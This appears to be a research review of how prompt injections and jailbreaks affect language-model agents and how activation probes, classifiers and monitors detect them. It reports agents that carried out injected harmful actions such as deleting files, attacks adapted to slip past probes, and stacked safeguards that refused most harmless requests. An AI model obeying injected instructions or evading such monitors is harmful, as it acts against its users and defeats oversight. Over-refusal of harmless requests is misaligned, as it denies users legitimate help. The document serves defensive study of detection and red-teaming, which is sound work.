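An injection's success can also depend on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and injection that had worked in one agent program and repeated them in two commercial ones. Only 102, or 22.4 percent, worked again. Some of that decline is due to chance, because they chose only combinations that had already succeeded once. Still, a vulnerability that depends this much on that software is hard to describe as a general loss of safety.

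*Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) comes closest to testing how broadly safety weakens. It examines agents that learned skills from users' legitimate requests. With these skills, the agents carried out harmful injected instructions in 119 of 162 conversations, compared with 1 of 162 without them. The harmful actions included deleting files and inventing calendar events, neither of which had appeared during learning. The agents still delivered the summary the user wanted in 88.3 percent of conversations.

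This is a large off-target effect, since learning from permitted actions made the agents obey injected instructions to take harmful ones. But the researchers selected the 27 harmful instructions through an initial screening, so the 73 percent success rate may not be typical. An agent with learned skills also recognized one disguised form of injection that the original agent had followed 75 percent of the time. The learning therefore seems to have made agents more likely to act on ordinary task instructions in documents, but not more vulnerable to every kind of attack.

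### A direct test of breadth

No published experiment appears to have subjected an agent to a prompt injection and then had its user make an ordinary harmful request. Dziemian and colleagues' competition could not test this, because each attempt ended after the agent's first turn. Such an experiment would show whether following an injection affects a model's later refusals.

The agent would first do a routine job, such as summarizing a document. Its user would then make a harmful request in plain words, chosen from several harm categories. The researchers would compare refusals after four different beginnings:

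- The agent summarizes a clean document.
- The document contains an injection that asks for a harmless extra action.
- The document is clean, and the user asks for the same extra action.
- The agent uses no tools before the harmful request.

The third version would separate the effect of obeying a stranger from the effect of taking the action. The fourth is necessary because tool use may itself weaken refusals. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) examines such failures without any injection, in models that process images and text. It also tests whether refusals return when the model sees the original image and question again after using its tools, with no reminder about safety. An injection study could use the same check to see whether a long history had merely drawn the model's attention away from the request.

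The comparison should include every run, whether or not the injection worked, because the runs in which it worked may involve tasks or wordings that make the model more compliant anyway. With 400 harmful requests in each version and a normal refusal rate of 95 percent, the experiment could reliably detect a drop of about four percentage points.

Existing evidence suggests that prompt injections have a small effect on later refusals, at least when they imitate a user. Liu and colleagues found that bad advice in tool results rarely changed later answers unless the context included an instruction to continue it.

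A second, unrelated injection would test whether the first made the agent more likely to follow instructions in documents, which could happen even if the agent still refuses its user's harmful requests. Injections that imitate the model's own reasoning would need a separate test, because they can make the model comply with an accompanying request it would otherwise refuse, and they might continue to affect the model while they remain in its context.

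## Can a single probe detect a compromised context?

If every compromised context changed a model's activations in the same way, one probe trained to read that change would detect them all. If different attacks change different things, a probe can catch only the attacks that affect what it reads. The evidence so far fits the idea of different changes better. Probes have scored almost perfectly on some attacks and missed every example of others. A probe might look for at least five things:

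- Harmful content in the request or the reply. This probe would miss an injection that asks for a routine action, such as marking an email as read.
- Suppressed refusal. Harmless requests also produce weak activity along the refusal direction, so the probe would need a separate reading of harm to tell a successful jailbreak from an ordinary question.
- The presence of an injection. A model may ignore the injection, and a jailbreak typed by the user contains none.
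- Diverted attention, meaning that the model draws less on the user's task and more on outside text.
- A changed persona. Similar behavior does not guarantee a similar signal here: Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two models to behave almost identically, and probes detected one more than 95 percent of the time and the other almost never.

### How to read a detector's score

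A probe gives each input a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Researchers usually summarize a probe's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

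In an invented example, three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless inputs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. These make nine pairs of an attack and a harmless input. The attack scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe is useful. Suppose every attack scores higher than 95 percent of harmless inputs but lower than the other 5 percent, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. If the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1 percent of harmless inputs, the threshold has to be higher than every attack's score, so the probe detects no attacks.

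### Failed and successful injections

A detector can be good at finding injections the model ignores and much worse at finding those it follows. In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey tested five detectors on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. They gave each model 2,000 injections and compared the detectors' scores on these with the scores on 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format. The table gives the AUROC separately for injections the model followed and those it didn't.

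| Detector | What it looks for | Qwen, followed | Qwen, not followed | Gemma, followed | Gemma, not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | Concepts related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention diverted from the task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | Outside text that resembles a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
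| Exposure probe | An injection in the latest material | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens did better on failed injections with both models, and the other three did better on successful ones. An operator using PIShield to find hijacked models would therefore get the clearest alarms when the model had resisted.

Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy for both the detector and the model to recognize, so the model tends not to follow it. A subtle one may leave a weaker trace of recognition but influence the answer more. Attention Tracker measures something closer to that influence, because a model has to draw on an injected instruction to follow it. This explanation fits the exposure probe less well, because that probe did better on successful attacks even though its developers trained it, like PIShield, to detect that an injection was present.

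The way the researchers assembled the attacks may have contributed to the split. They replaced some failed injections with strengthened versions that worked, all made with the same method. On Gemma, these made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks, so a detector could have reacted to their shared wording. On Qwen, they made up only 53 of 800, and the detectors split the same way, so the replacements probably don't explain the whole pattern. The researchers also had to adapt several detectors to a common format, which may have changed how well they worked.

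Stronger evidence that presence and success are different signals comes from Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, who trained a separate probe for each. Both probes read how each attention head divides its attention between the operator's instructions and the data that the model is processing:

ρ = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data)

If a head gives 30 percent of its attention to the instructions, 20 percent to the data and the rest to formatting, ρ is 0.6. If an injection in the data shifts 20 points from the instructions to the data, ρ falls to 0.2.

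The presence probe reached an average AUROC of 1.000 on all six models in the study. But when Qin and colleagues used its score to predict which injections would succeed, the AUROC was only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the probe trained on success. The two probes also relied on largely different heads. In Qwen3-8B, the presence probe typically used about ten heads, and the success probe used 100 to 300.

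This difference matters to users because an application that rejects every document containing an injection also abandons the user's legitimate task. In one test with Qwen3-8B, 322 of 500 injections failed without any defense. The presence probe alone would have rejected all 322. When the researchers required both probes to flag an input before rejecting it, they rejected only 12.4 percent of the 322, and eight of the 500 injections succeeded undetected.

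The presence probe's perfect scores may partly reflect an easy test. Attention Tracker also scored 1.000 on every model in *BASIS*, but its overall AUROC in Gupta and Tembey's comparison was 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma. The two evaluations used different models and data, so the same method can score perfectly in one setting and much lower in another.

### Do probes transfer to new attacks?

A single probe would have to work on attacks its developers had never seen. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods. They trained probes on five open-weight models to predict from the end of the prompt whether a jailbreak would succeed. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

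When the training data included every jailbreak method, the probes were more than 80 percent accurate on three of the models and at least 70 percent accurate on the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70 percent and often worse than guessing. Only the Mistral model, which had no safety fine-tuning, gave consistently better results. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks succeed through different features of the prompt.

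Small samples may explain some of the poor transfer. With Llama 3.2 3B, even the most effective method worked on only 14 percent of requests, or about 42 out of 300, which leaves few successes for a probe to learn from. But a shortage of examples would only push accuracy toward 50 percent, the same as guessing. Accuracy below that suggests that some features linked to success with one method are linked to failure with another.

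Qin and colleagues, by contrast, found that a presence probe trained on one type of injection also detected the others. They trained a probe on each of six types and tested it on all six, in four combinations of task and instructions. Every pair of training and test types had an AUROC of 1.000.

Kirch and colleagues predicted whether an attack would succeed, while Qin and colleagues' transfer test only covered detecting whether an injection was present. The six injection types also had more in common than the 35 jailbreak methods. All six placed an instruction inside data that the model was supposed to process, and the probe had information about which part of the input was data. A jailbreak comes from the user, so it crosses no such boundary, and the 35 methods included approaches as different as altered spelling and long lists of examples. The good transfer in *BASIS* is therefore evidence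 of a common sign that an injection is present, but not that an attack has worked.

Detectors seem to transfer more easily to new topics than to new methods. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) reports that its detector did nearly as well on jailbreaks with harmful goals absent from its calibration data as on those with goals included in it. That fits the evidence that a model's refusals of different kinds of harm have much in common.

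Adding more attacks to the training data may not solve the problem either. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., November 2026) tested four detectors on four older open-weight models and twelve families of jailbreaks. One of the detectors, MTK, compares an input's activations with those of 1,600 labelled examples, half harmless and half malicious. The researchers replaced some of the malicious examples with others that resembled a particular attack, keeping the total the same, and found that improving detection of one family could reduce detection of others.

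### A good harm probe that missed every attack

A probe that recognizes plainly worded harmful requests can fail to detect them once an attacker disguises them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) trained a linear probe on a middle layer of the 2023 model Vicuna 7B. It separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.933, and at its working threshold it blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of 300 attacked versions. The highest-scoring attack was well below the threshold, so lowering the threshold slightly would not have helped.

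The attacks in that test took the probe into account, as a determined attacker who knew the defense would. But the probe also blocked only 22 percent of requests containing a fixed adversarial suffix that the researchers had not adapted to it. A similar probe on Llama 2 7B blocked 93 percent of requests with such a suffix, so the same kind of probe can work well on one model and poorly on another.

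The adapted attacks did less well against the Llama 2 probe, which blocked 48 of 100. That figure overstates the probe's value, because the attack had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests when no defense was in place.

The probe's threshold didn't carry over to other harmless text. Alotaibi and Ahmed set it to block 1 percent of a collection of general instructions, and the Vicuna probe then blocked 26 percent of the harmless requests in their benchmark. Those requests were a hard test because the benchmark pairs each one with a harmful request on a similar subject. But Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar problem with messages from real users. When they set MTK's threshold for 5 percent false alarms on ordinary instructions, it raised false alarms on 12 to 27 percent of those messages, depending on the model.

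A probe may respond to something other than harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed trained another probe on an early layer of Vicuna. It distinguished two collections of harmless text with an AUROC of 0.866, but harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of only 0.643, which suggests that it had mostly learned to detect subject matter or style.

### Probes in commercial systems

The best evidence for probes comes from companies that use them to detect one kind of danger at a time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system's probe reads activations from every layer as Claude processes the conversation and writes its reply.

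The researchers label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token, and a dangerous reply can begin harmlessly. Weighting all tokens equally in training would penalize the probe for correctly scoring a harmless opening as harmless. The training therefore gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. It also averages scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't raise an alarm.

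The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to break the system, none of which were in any classifier's training data. When the threshold was set to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations, about 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeded. The probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 with a tiny fraction of the computation, because it uses activations that the model has already computed. For an open model of moderate size, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model.

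Anthropic uses the probe together with a larger classifier. The probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to the classifier, and the final score is a weighted average of the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges for refusal. People then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but no universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

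These are strong results for the system as a whole, though they don't prove it is safer than its predecessors. Testing of an earlier version found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none.

Anthropic's probe may do better than the one on Vicuna partly because it also reads the reply. Attackers can disguise a request for weapons instructions in many ways, but the model still has to produce the instructions. *HARC* found that the harm signal returned during the reply even after attacks that had suppressed it in the prompt. A probe that reads the reply can therefore catch attacks that have little else in common. However, it detects dangerous content whether or not the context is compromised, and it would miss an injection that changes a meeting time.

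Google's probes check only the prompt for requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained them on short inputs and tested them under conditions that differed from the training data. The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers instructed to classify the same prompts. The missed-attack columns give the percentage of attacks that each detector failed to flag.

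| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | New jailbreaks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | 10.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 9.5 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 38.5 | 82.1 |
| Highest-scoring short passage | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
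| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens fails on long inputs because harmless text dilutes the signal. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but about −0.99 in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful request. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids dilution, but a long harmless prompt has many more tokens that could score high by chance. The probe that the researchers selected averages scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, which worked well against both dilution and accidental high scores.

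That probe still missed 42 percent of the new jailbreaks, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not greatly reduce how often attackers succeed when they adapt to the defense. As at Anthropic, a combination worked best. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8 percent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than with either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

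### What a second probe adds

A second probe helps only to the extent that it catches what the other one misses. Suppose that two probes each miss 20 percent of attacks and that an alarm from either is enough to block an input. If their misses are independent, both fail on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent of attacks. If they always fail together, they still miss 20 percent, and the second probe adds nothing. For any two detectors with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of attacks that gets past both is

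p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is now the correlation between their misses. With miss rates of 20 percent, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 means that 12 percent of attacks get through.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and compared the harmful requests on which each one failed. The correlation was highest between their two probes, at 0.65, but two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever defense is in place, so most of the 0.65 may not come from a weakness the probes share.

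The formula can't be applied directly to these correlations because it assumes that both detectors see the same input, whereas the researchers tailored the attacks to each safeguard. So the researchers also attacked the safeguards in combination. Based on the separate results, attacks on the six weaker safeguards combined were expected to succeed on 47 percent of requests, but they succeeded on 57 percent. The best of the six alone had allowed 65 percent, so combining them helped less than half as much as expected.

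Extra safeguards also add false alarms. If two probes each flag 1 percent of harmless inputs, blocking every input that either one flags can block up to 2 percent of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full set of seven safeguards refused 83 percent of the benchmark's harmless requests, compared with 8 percent for the model alone. Some of the safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused alone.

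Combining detectors is more effective when they work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging their probe's score with a separate classifier's reduced attack success more than averaging the scores of two separate classifiers. The probe's and classifier's scores were also less correlated on jailbreak attempts than the two classifiers' scores were, even though all three detectors were trained on the same kind of data. This is probably because a separate classifier processes the text independently, while a probe uses the protected model's internal processing of it.

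### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 contexts is compromised, and a probe detects 90 percent of those and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the rest. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 contexts.

| | Compromised | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts | 100 | 99,900 |
| Alarms | 90 | 999 |

Of the 1,089 alarms, 90 (about 8 percent) are real attacks. An operator who refused every flagged request would deny an answer to about eleven harmless users for each attack stopped. The lowest false-alarm rate that Tehabsim and colleagues measured for MTK on real prompts, with a threshold set from ordinary instructions, was about 12 percent. At that rate, fewer than 1 percent of alarms would be real attacks.

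A second check on the flagged contexts can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same accuracy as the probe and its errors are independent of the probe's, it confirms 81 of the 90 real alarms and only about ten of the 999 false ones, so 89 percent of the remaining alarms are real. However, the system now misses 19 attacks instead of 10. An operator can reduce that number by lowering the probe's threshold, since a false alarm at this stage only triggers the second check. Anthropic's system works this way, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges that its probe sends to the second check end up flagged for refusal.

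### Choosing, testing and combining probes

Operators should choose a probe based on what they want to prevent. To keep an agent from obeying a stranger's instructions, they will get more use from a probe that tracks attention or predicts whether an injection will succeed than from one that only detects injections. A probe that only detects injections may be enough for screening documents before a model acts on them, if the operator can accept rejecting some that the model would have handled safely. To prevent dangerous answers, operators should run the probe on the reply as well as the prompt, and they will probably need training data for each kind of danger.

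Tests should include attack methods that the developers left out of training and report the detection rate for each one, because an average can hide a method that the probe almost never catches. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend measuring detection at a fixed, low false-alarm rate and checking that rate on text similar to what the system will receive. Checking such a low rate takes a large sample. With 500 harmless prompts, a probe with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would raise about five false alarms, and a result of five is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4 to 2.3 percent.

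Separating successful attacks from failed ones is just as important. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes measuring detection only on cases where the model's output was harmful, so that detecting failed attacks doesn't raise a probe's score. It also suggests checks for probes that react to superficial features, such as particular words or the length of an attack template. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Fomin in which probes had learned to recognize which dataset an example came from and did much worse on datasets left out of their training. Leaving whole datasets out of training, as well as whole attack methods, guards against this problem.

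Operators who combine probes should test the candidates on the same inputs, choose ones that miss different attacks, and then have people attack the combined system. They will also need to watch for new attack methods after release. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui et al., 2026) describes a monitor that does this by comparing the activations from the last ten attack prompts with those of each known attack method. If even the best match remains poor for three steps in a row, the monitor sends every later prompt for stricter review.

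Adding this kind of monitor to an existing detector stopped 7 to 10 percent of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. The version that uses only recent prompts recognized 46 percent of new attack sources, and the one that uses the whole history recognized 65 percent. However, Qian and colleagues assume a stream of attack prompts. In a real service, harmless prompts would far outnumber attacks, so the monitor would depend on another detector to pick out the attacks.
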